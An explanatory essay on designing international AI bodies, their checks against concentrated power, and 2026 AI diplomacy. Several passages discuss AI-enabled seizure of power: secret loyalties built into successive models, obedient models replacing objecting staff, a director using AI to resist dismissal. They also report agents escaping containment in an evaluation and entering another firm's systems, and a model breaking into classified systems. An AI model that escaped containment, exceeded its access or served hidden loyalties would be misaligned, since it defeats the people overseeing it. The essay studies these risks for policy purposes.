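# Federal and decentralised international bodies for AI, and the checks that keep their power from being concentrated

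## What international bodies do, and the AI bodies now proposed

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty, with its own organs and staff. The United Nations is the best known. Hundreds of others do narrower jobs, such as writing aviation rules, lending to governments in financial trouble and inspecting chemical plants. Governments, researchers and campaigners now want one or more such bodies for artificial intelligence. They want this because a handful of companies in very few countries build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while an accident or misuse could hurt people anywhere.

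Proposals for international AI bodies range from a forum where states share information to an AI authority, an international body with binding powers over the development or use of advanced AI. An authority strong enough to stop a dangerous model would hold power that people might try to seize, so the debate now includes questions that older organisations have faced for decades: how to split power between a common body and its members, how to spread it over several places, who besides governments should have a say, and what can stop the body if it goes wrong.

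### The parts of an international organisation

Most international organisations have a similar structure. An assembly of all members meets once a year or less often, usually gives each state one vote, and approves the budget and the general programme. A smaller council meets far more often and makes most of the important decisions. A secretariat of international civil servants, led by a director-general or secretary-general, prepares the papers, runs the programmes and, in some organisations, sends out inspectors. Some organisations also have a court or similar body that rules on disputes between members. States set the powers of each organ in the founding treaty, and changing that treaty later generally requires the consent of a large share of the members, so early choices are hard to undo.

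The Iran case at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, illustrates how a decision moves through these parts. In 2003 inspectors from the IAEA's secretariat found that Iran had for years failed to report nuclear material and activities. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, put the findings before the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. More than two years later, in September 2005, the Board found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had not complied with its obligations. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the matter to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. The General Conference, the IAEA's assembly of all members, elects part of the Board but had no vote on the finding. No court took part, because the IAEA has none of its own.

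So the inspectors could inspect Iran but not punish it. The Board could condemn Iran even though some states voted against doing so. The Security Council could punish Iran, but only because none of its five permanent members used a veto.

### Delegation and pooling

States had given up control in that story in two ways, which political scientists call delegation and pooling. States delegate when they grant authority to an independent organ, such as a secretariat or a court. The IAEA's inspectors have delegated authority, because no government writes their findings. States pool authority when they decide jointly under a rule that gives no single state a veto, as the IAEA's Board of Governors does when it decides by majority. The Security Council pools authority only in part, because five of its fifteen members have a veto.

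*Measuring International Authority*, a book and dataset by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and several co-authors, is built around this distinction and scores organisations separately for delegation and pooling. Separate scores are useful because a body can have a lot of one and little of the other. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, has a lot of delegation and very little pooling. Its members take nearly all their decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. But they handed trade disputes to independent panels and, until 2019, to an Appellate Body whose rulings stood unless every member agreed to reject them.

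The difference between delegation and pooling matters when designing an AI body because each carries a different danger. Officials or judges with delegated powers may gradually depart from what the members wanted. Under pooling, a majority may impose a decision on a minority. A tribunal can restrain a secretariat that exceeds its mandate, but it offers little to a state that has lost a lawful vote. That state would need a different protection, such as a higher voting threshold or a right to leave.

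### Five powers

Proposals for AI bodies are easier to compare using a list of five powers, ordered roughly by how far each intrudes on what states and firms do.

| Power | What the body may do | An example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gather evidence and publish assessments | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate science |
| Set standards | Write rules for states or firms to apply | The International Civil Aviation Organization writes air safety standards |
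| Inspect | Send its own people to check compliance | The IAEA inspects nuclear sites |
| License or halt | Permit an activity, refuse it or order it to stop | The International Seabed Authority grants contracts for deep-sea mineral exploration and can suspend operations to prevent serious environmental harm |
| Build and own | Run the technology itself | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, operates its own accelerators |

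The first four powers build on one another. An inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and an official who orders a halt should have an inspector's findings. Building and owning systems is a different kind of power. CERN regulates nobody, and a joint AI laboratory could own the world's most capable systems without having authority over anyone else's.

A body's position on the ladder doesn't determine its legal force. Standards can be voluntary or binding, and inspectors may or may not need their host's permission to enter. A body with modest powers can matter more than one with extensive powers if only the first one's decisions are binding.

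### What counts as a check

A check is any rule or organ that lets someone block, overturn or change what a body does. A working check is one that has demonstrably blocked, overturned or changed a decision that the body or its strongest member wanted.

The WTO's dispute system passed that test at least once against its most powerful member. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. In November 2003 the Appellate Body upheld a ruling that the tariffs broke WTO rules, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs. President George W. Bush lifted the US tariffs that December. The threat of retaliation probably mattered as much as the ruling, but the ruling made the retaliation lawful.

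Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and any permanent member can veto that recommendation. The UN has never expelled a member. When a majority of the Security Council wanted to expel South Africa in 1974, Britain, France and the United States vetoed the proposal. The clause formally applies to every state, but it has never restrained those with the most power to do harm, and a permanent member could veto its own expulsion.

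Clauses like that are why the definition requires a record of a check changing a decision. Drafters can easily add safeguards to a treaty, and a powerful state gives up little by agreeing to one it expects never to face. A good check may never need using, because officials who fear it behave. If there is evidence of this, such as a withdrawn draft or a plan cut back, the check has changed a decision and counts as working. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether the check deterred anyone or was irrelevant. The definition will therefore miss some checks that work silently, but that seems a smaller mistake than trusting an AI authority to safeguards that have never restrained anyone.

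### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

Most of what governments have set up for AI belongs on the lowest rung. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The panel released a preliminary report there. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) read that report as urgent evidence for guardrails, but they are not neutral, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had lobbied for such a panel.

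Neither body can tell anyone to do anything, and that will not change soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both, told Stokel-Walker that the only point at which states can review them, and perhaps give them more teeth, comes in 2027 or 2028. In the meantime any member state can put a resolution to the General Assembly. The Assembly has an informal plenary on AI set for 15 December, meant to build support for the next Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

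China has instead founded a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there on 16 July to establish it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Stan (*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

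Of the initiatives of 2026, WAICO comes closest to being a full international organisation, with a founding agreement, a seat and members. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims fit a body that advises and might later set standards, but they do not imply a power to inspect. Its internal rules determine what its organs could decide against a member's will.

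The dialogue between the United States and China has no organs. The two governments agreed to it in September as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's purposes: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

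After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both sides to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is similar but more general. The arrangement involves no delegation or pooling, so it lasts only as long as both leaders want it to. On the ladder, it amounts to mutual advice, plus a telephone line if the incident channel comes into use.

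#### Standards without a standard-setter

Some agreements are more specific but have weaker institutions behind them. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which states and companies signed a declaration on the safety of advanced models. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and a public repository of tools and test results. Developers promised to disclose capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels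 for whistleblowers.

The Paris Call mentions the power to halt, which is high on the ladder, but leaves that power with each company. National authorities keep oversight of the safety standards. The text creates no common body and expresses only an interest in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed to the absence of shared limits on risk. That criticism seems fair, because two companies can keep every promise in the declaration and still disagree about which model is too dangerous to run.

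Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His other requests were milder: comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, without one model for all countries, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The organisers did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP, says the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wanted the framework to help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing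 risk. He also said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six. This gap explains the emphasis on national capacity, because a common standard is of little use to a government that has nobody to apply it.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work on his framework will fall to a successor.

#### Proposals that reach further

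The broadest official call for a new institution, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Its signatories are the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries. The text remains open for others to endorse.

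The signatories want UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Agreeing to "explore" this would not commit states to doing it. Setting standards is clearly the second rung, but "enable verification" could mean either that the institution would carry out inspections itself, as the IAEA does, or that it would supply methods and accredit testers while others carry out the inspections. The rest of the call suggests the weaker reading, since the signatories ask companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. A duty to convene states would be new and useful, but states could meet without deciding anything.

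Only one government proposal includes the power to stop AI models. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, wants the European Union to lead the way to an international agreement, and wants an expert team able to slow or stop risky models, as Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* on 1 December, the day EU ministers met in Brussels. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises Politico's reporting, reports that Tanács said the EU should speak with one voice, and that the French and Estonian ministers stressed Europe's part in shaping safety rules and the need for a shared understanding of the risks. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. Tanács's expert team is still only a proposal, and the other ministers' reported remarks did not go as far as his.

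A national government has already used something like this power alone. In June the US government directed Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. Supporters of an international authority can cite this as a reason to share the power, though opponents can ask whether such an authority's orders would be any easier to contest.

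No government initiative of 2026 includes a proposal for an international body to build and own frontier AI. The closest is a proposal from participants at Bridgetown for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Ownership of the hardware would be shared, but the purpose would be access rather than control.

### Who has not signed

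The United States and China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call. Britain and France did not sign the September call either, but both signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not. An early press count of signatories gave six states and ten companies, the Dutch government's list had nine of each, and by 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call, so the camps overlap slightly.

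China has its own rival organisation in Shanghai, takes part in the bilateral dialogue, and has so far not joined texts that European governments wrote. The United States objects on principle. Trump has said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though VOA also quotes him as saying that the technology has some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Bessent gave a strategic reason as well, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

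The US government's refusal has limits. Bessent took part in the Paris discussions without signing, and his government accepted an incident channel with its chief rival. According to Oweke, the United States also produced the first UN resolution on AI. But the Trump administration rejects a common rule-maker, and an AI authority cannot do without one. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond discussion depends on convincing the US government, which he called "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker describes as a former member of the UN's scientific panel, was more specific about the difficulty. She said the brakes are in the hands of a few AI companies and the few governments that host them.

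In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the Paris principles. A company that wants European customers might then accept the principles even if its host government will not sign them. But such a condition could be hard to enforce before a product is sold. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the other incidents that Biometric Update describes, this happened in testing, before any customer had the product. The Paris principles do cover training and internal use, but a regulator controlling market access would have to rely on the company's own account of those activities unless somebody had the right to inspect the company.

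## How an AI authority could itself concentrate power

Whoever holds the right to inspect AI companies or halt their work could misuse it. *Does AI governance needs a "Federalist papers" debate?*, a short July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many Americans of the founding era feared that a federal government would become a tyranny. Its author credits the founders with taking that fear seriously and limiting the new government's powers, which won them the support they needed. The author would like a similar debate about AI. Such a debate needs to define the danger and explain how it could arise.

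### Concentrated power and strong power

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide for many, and neither the people a decision hurts nor anyone acting for them can stop, reverse or change it in time to help. For example, an appeal that takes three years does not help a company that will be bankrupt in six months.

An authority can have strong powers without those powers being concentrated, if others can check how it uses them. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one type overnight, at enormous cost to the manufacturer. But the manufacturer can go to court, legislators can summon the officials, and foreign authorities can reach their own conclusions. In March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. A three-person committee that decides which AI models schools may buy, without giving reasons or hearing appeals, has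 much less power, but that power is more concentrated. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was troubling mainly because it was unclear how anyone could contest it. The strength of the order was less troubling, since many governments can halt a dangerous product.

Legal authority is also only one kind of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists five: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. An AI authority with few legal powers could still hold a great deal of epistemic power, meaning power over what others can know, if its staff were the only people who understood what the leading models can do. Governments would then have to rely on its judgement of which models were dangerous.

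In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant classified governments by how rulers use their power as well as by how many people rule. He called a government despotic when the same people make the laws and carry them out, because the rulers then treat the public will as their own. He counted even direct democracy as despotism, since "all" decide matters there against an individual who disagrees. By that standard, a large membership does not in itself keep an AI authority from being despotic. A hundred governments would be acting as despots if they wrote the rules for AI and then voted on how to apply them to one unpopular state.

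### Four routes

The most obvious route is seizure by the body's own leadership. A director-general might ignore the council, stay on after their term ends, or use the organisation's assets for private ends. The risk depends largely on what the body owns. Most international organisations have little to seize beyond an office building and a payroll, which is one reason nobody has made much of an attempt.

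A dominant state could instead capture the body from outside, perhaps without breaking any rules, by paying the largest share of its budget, hosting its headquarters, and supplying most of the people who have the necessary skills and security clearances. This would be easier in AI than in fisheries, for example, because few countries have frontier developers or make advanced chips. If most of the laboratories worth inspecting are in one country, inspectors need that country's goodwill to do their work.

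Firms can capture an AI authority because it depends on their knowledge. The companies that build frontier models know far more about them than any regulator does, so an authority would probably recruit from those companies, borrow their tests and ask them where to set its thresholds. Even without bribery, officials who share the industry's assumptions may sincerely conclude that only a developer with a thousand safety engineers should have a licence. That rule would exclude smaller competitors, and the few developers that meet it would support it.

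The slowest route is growth of the mandate, which doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The economist Bryan Caplan describes it in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his example, governments find that they cannot solve environmental problems one unanimous treaty at a time, so they agree to a single treaty that binds everyone to a common policy, and they put economic pressure on states that refuse to join. They then set up a global environmental agency. Because environmental policy affects most of the economy, an agency able to achieve its goals ends up running much of what used to be domestic policy. Caplan thinks this would make world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable. An AI authority could grow in the same way, since AI is coming to affect most of the economy too.

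Caplan's real-world case, the European Economic Community, supports only half of his worry. This trading bloc, which became the European Union, gained powers far beyond trade, but a parliament and a court grew along with them, governments ratified each new treaty, and Britain was able to leave. A body becomes more powerful as its mandate grows, and that power becomes concentrated if the checks stay as they were when the body was small.

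### The argument in five premises

The case against a powerful AI authority combines several claims that people often make separately:

1. Stopping dangerous AI takes strong powers.
2. People can turn those powers to other ends, such as surveillance or selective licensing.
3. Someone will have the motive and the opportunity to do so.
4. The usual limits on international bodies (no army, budgets that members pay, staff who can refuse or leak) weaken if the body commands advanced AI.
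5. With no rival left, the abuse may be lasting.

If all five premises are true, a few people could rule everyone else through an institution that states created to protect people from AI. How far each premise is true depends a lot on the body's powers.

#### How much power it takes to stop AI

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for strong powers in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which he means fully autonomous AI vastly more capable than humans, because he sees no technical way to keep it under control. He also thinks states could enforce a ban. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that make them. The data centres that house the chips use as much electricity as small cities and are visible to satellites.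 Under his proposal, states that joined an agreement would police their own territory and respond to violations elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

An inspector can use these strong powers without owning AI, because counting chips and checking what a data centre is doing require access and expertise. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear facilities, but the IAEA, which states founded a decade later, inspects plants that belong to others. Miotti's scheme hardly has an authority at all, since the states carry out most of it themselves.

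Miotti's forecast also gives reason to doubt that a narrow inspectorate would stay narrow. He expects algorithms to improve and hardware to become smaller and more efficient, so that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence might be too small to monitor. He concludes that governments must act quickly. But a ban would have to keep holding as those resources shrink. An inspectorate that began with a few enormous data centres would have to watch smaller and smaller ones to do the same job, so advances in the technology would create pressure to extend its mandate.

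The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put it back. To survive such a draw, he argues, the world might need two things it lacks: policing that can stop almost every individual who tries to cause mass destruction, and global governance that can make every state cooperate. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

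A reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom, points out that he claims only that protection against such technologies is a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Readers often mistake this for a recommendation, but he leaves the overall balance open and warns that a pernicious ideology or special interest could capture a world government and prevent any alternative to itself. For AI, the hypothesis matters most if dangerous systems become cheap enough to build at home. As long as they need a power station's output, it is a weak argument for surveillance of private homes.

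#### What else the powers could do

UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how a country can use an international inspection body for spying. The Security Council set up a special commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, and the commission destroyed many of them. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover in its teams. The inspectors needed unusual access to do their job well, and that access made their teams attractive to an intelligence service.

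AI inspectors would face similar temptations, because those who can see what a data centre is computing may also see trade secrets and, where the centre serves the public, what people type into their chatbots. Licensing officials could delay a licence for a developer from a disfavoured country while its competitors catch up. They could also attach a condition about what a model may tell its users about politics and call it a safety rule.

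Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, thinks people should accept some intrusion for the sake of safety. He asks whether they would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an international inspectorate might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan dismisses this as best-case thinking. Both have a point. The intrusion Wright describes is reasonable largely because inspectors would search a freezer only in the unlikely event that evidence cast suspicion on its owner, and without that safeguard they could search anyone they liked.

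Some powers are also easier for officials to misuse than others. A register of advanced chips shows where the hardware is but almost nothing about citizens, while continuous access to what the chips are doing reveals a lot. Bostrom suggests a middle course in which several independent parties must give permission before a monitoring system can operate, and each official sees only what a particular decision requires. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but does not claim that anyone would achieve it in practice. Until someone does, the danger is probably better judged by how much information a treaty lets inspectors collect than by how it says they may use it.

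#### Motive and opportunity

Abuse can begin with ordinary management decisions rather than with a would-be dictator. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give several examples in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In one, a leading AI project trains a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but the managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The finished system will therefore carry out instructions that are unethical but legal, and some of those could later help someone else stage a coup, even though the managers chose obedience for the sake of productivity.

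Caplan finds another motive in the fear that leads people to create such bodies. He thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement accepts that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. He repeated on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could lead to something worse. He grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, but argues that past generations often thought their problems more intolerable than they were. If Miotti is right about extinction, Caplan's warning is a reason to build the authority carefully, but it doesn't show that states should do without one.

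International bodies have so far failed through weakness much more often than through tyranny. The IAEA was slow to reach its finding on Iran, the UN has never used its power to expel a member, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. No director-general has used an international organisation to become ruler of its members. Judging by this record, an AI authority is more likely to do too little than too much.

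That record deserves considerable weight when judging a body that only inspects, but less when judging one that owns frontier AI, because none of the organisations in the record held anything that would let a director-general defy the members. A weak body can also be captured. An inspectorate that is short of money and staff, and relies on one country for chips, funding and intelligence, is easier for that country to capture than a well-funded one, and a powerful state may prefer to keep it weak.

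#### What happens to the usual limits

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues think this dependence on other people has spread power through every society, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end the dependence. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyberattack, persuasion and strategy, and that can run robots as well as computers. They stress that these capabilities far exceed those of the systems that existed when they wrote.

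They identify three ways in which such AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. They could give systems secret loyalties and have each generation of AI build them into the next, until some of those systems are running an army. Or they could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack. They estimate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock.

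Their analysis concerns companies and national governments, but it carries over to the ordinary limits on an international organisation:

| Usual limit | Why it works now | How command of advanced AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No army | The body cannot use force against its members | AI could design autonomous weapons or take over weapons that states already have |
| Members pay the budget | States can withhold money | Selling AI services could bring in more than the members contribute |
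| Staff can refuse or leak | Orders need human hands | AI could do the work of the staff who would have objected |

The first row is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, but those coups each took place in one country. An authority in Geneva or Nairobi would face the armed forces of many states, some with nuclear weapons, and would have to deal with all of them before any understood what was happening. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, it is evidence that AI can defeat strong digital defences, but controlling the armed forces behind those defences is a much larger task.

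Staff refusal could weaken much sooner, through ordinary cost-saving automation. An organisation that automates its audits, legal advice and security checks gradually loses the people who would have noticed something wrong. This could affect an inspectorate too, even if it builds no AI, because it will probably use AI to read documents and analyse data. If it buys every system from one supplier, that supplier gains influence over the inspections. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which seems equally good advice for an international body.

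#### Abuse that lasts

Caplan bases his argument that abuse could last on how totalitarian regimes ended. Military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because their successors no longer wanted to make the sacrifices needed to keep them. Caplan thinks the most important reason for this was that freer and richer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere lived better, and they lost faith. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but then it would miss new ideas and fall behind its rivals. A world government would face neither problem, because its elite would have no other country to compare it with and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

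Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance, which he admits involves guesswork, that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5 per cent figure would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. Caplan also allows for cases in between, where only some countries merge, so his own figure could differ.

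An AI authority leaves the number of countries unchanged, but that alone does not justify applying Caplan's 0.1 per cent figure. Caplan counts countries because separate countries can compete, set an example and, if necessary, fight. If 190 governments remained but one body held the only advanced AI, they might be unable to do any of these things. An authority that inspects many developers, and stops any of them from pulling far ahead, would preserve the competition that Caplan wants. The number of countries therefore matters less here than whether the world still has independent centres of AI capability.

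Kant feared a world monarchy for a different reason. He thought that separate states, even at risk of war, were better than states fused under one overgrown power, because laws lose their force as a government's territory expands. Such a power would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. In *Perpetual Peace*, he argued for peace through a balance of powers in vigorous competition, not through despotism "on the graveyard of freedom". Caplan, by contrast, thinks a global tyranny could endure. Advanced AI makes Caplan's view more plausible, because it could let a ruler supervise distant provinces without relying on distant governors.

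Kant thought a world republic was right in theory but that states would not accept it, so he settled for an expanding alliance to prevent war, which he admitted would always be in danger of breaking down. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), connects Kant's fear of despotism with a state of states established by coercion. On that reading, how an authority is formed matters as well as how much power it has. Caplan is less reassured by consent. In a footnote, he reports Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replies that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger comes afterwards, when nowhere outside it is left to act as a safety valve.

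The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not leave. The same would be true of an AI authority whose rules applied everywhere, but only for the matters it controlled. A researcher it banned from the field could not resume her work abroad, though she could still move for a better tax system.

### The power that would exist anyway

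The alternative to an AI authority may be a world in which one company or government has such power, though the discussion so far has assumed that nobody would. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes how that could happen. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improves itself quickly enough, the project could gain such an advantage that it becomes a world government in practice, without anyone voting for it. How likely this is depends on how fast the AGI improves, how long it keeps improving and how little the project needs outside help. Forethought says that nobody yet knows any of these things.

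If it did happen, Forethought would prefer a project that several democracies run together. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore one. A single government could turn authoritarian, but in a joint project the other partners could resist if one of them did. The note also recommends making the arrangement explicitly temporary, so that the partners must renegotiate it after some years, as states did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. These are weakly held views about one scenario, and Forethought does not claim that a joint project is best overall.

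Members of a joint project would be better able to check one another, but outsiders would find it harder to restrain than a single government's project. According to the note, other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or by withholding parts of the chip supply chain. Both methods would work less well against a coalition, because it would have more military power and might contain the whole supply chain.

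Hadshar and Davidson are warier in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that merging several competing Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to detect each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which spreads the benefits. A merged project would have no such rivals, and it would work more closely with the US government. Its designers could write checks into its rules, but rules are easier to abolish than competitors, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

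The authors repeatedly call their conclusion very uncertain. Merging projects might reduce races between Western companies and make models harder to steal, though it might also push China to speed up. Critics object that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that the risk of AI taking over could outweigh the risk of people misusing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later advised governments to avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but deciding when it is necessary remains a hard judgement.

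The two Forethought notes are easier to reconcile than they look. If several projects would otherwise stay close together, merging them removes a working check on each. But if one project will pull far ahead regardless, that check will soon disappear, and joint control becomes more attractive. It might not be clear which case holds until it is too late to choose. That favours a body that can inspect projects and halt them, because it could act against a runaway leader without first merging the projects into one.

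### Three directors

How far a corrupt leader could abuse an AI authority depends heavily on the authority's powers. Suppose a capable, corrupt director-general wants to help the government that backed her appointment and to stay in office after her term ends. She might head a body that inspects frontier AI, one that licenses it or one that builds it. In all three, she has a five-year term, members pay for the budget and a council of states can dismiss her.

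A corrupt head of the inspecting body can send inspectors to some laboratories and spare others. She can soften a report on her patron's developers or pass their competitors' secrets to them. Hiding evidence of a dangerous model could have terrible consequences. But she cannot close a laboratory or punish a state, because acting on the inspectors' findings is left to governments. Members with satellites and intelligence services may catch her lying, and an inspector whose findings she has changed can go to the press. If the council dismisses her, she has no means of resisting, though she will still have the secrets she stole.

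Licensing lets the director reward some companies and punish others. She can approve her patron's model in a month and ask its competitor for another year of tests. Each decision looks technical, and a company that needs her approval next year may not want to complain this year. The companies she favours also gain a reason to lobby for an extension of her term. She still needs national authorities to enforce a refusal, and a rejected applicant has both a reason to challenge her and plenty of evidence to use. How far she can abuse her position depends largely on how quickly someone independent can review her decisions. Without such a review for several years, she could leave the world with a single licensed developer, which would then hold most of the power that an international body that builds AI itself would have had.

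The director of an international body that builds AI can use the AI itself to hold on to power. She can restrict access to the newest model on security grounds, which will sound responsible. She can replace the engineers most likely to object with a model, then have that model train its successor to obey her. She can also use the AI to draft her legal arguments, look for weaknesses in the council and earn money that the members do not control. If the council votes to dismiss her, it can enforce that decision only when somebody else is able to shut off the computers or take control of the model.

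*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some precautions against this kind of director: specialised internal auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for emergencies, including internal power grabs. These would help if the auditors could see what she was doing and the people carrying out the plan controlled something she did not. For instance, the country hosting the data centre could cut off its electricity. But the host could also do this to an honest director, so protecting the body against seizure by its leadership may leave it open to capture by a state.

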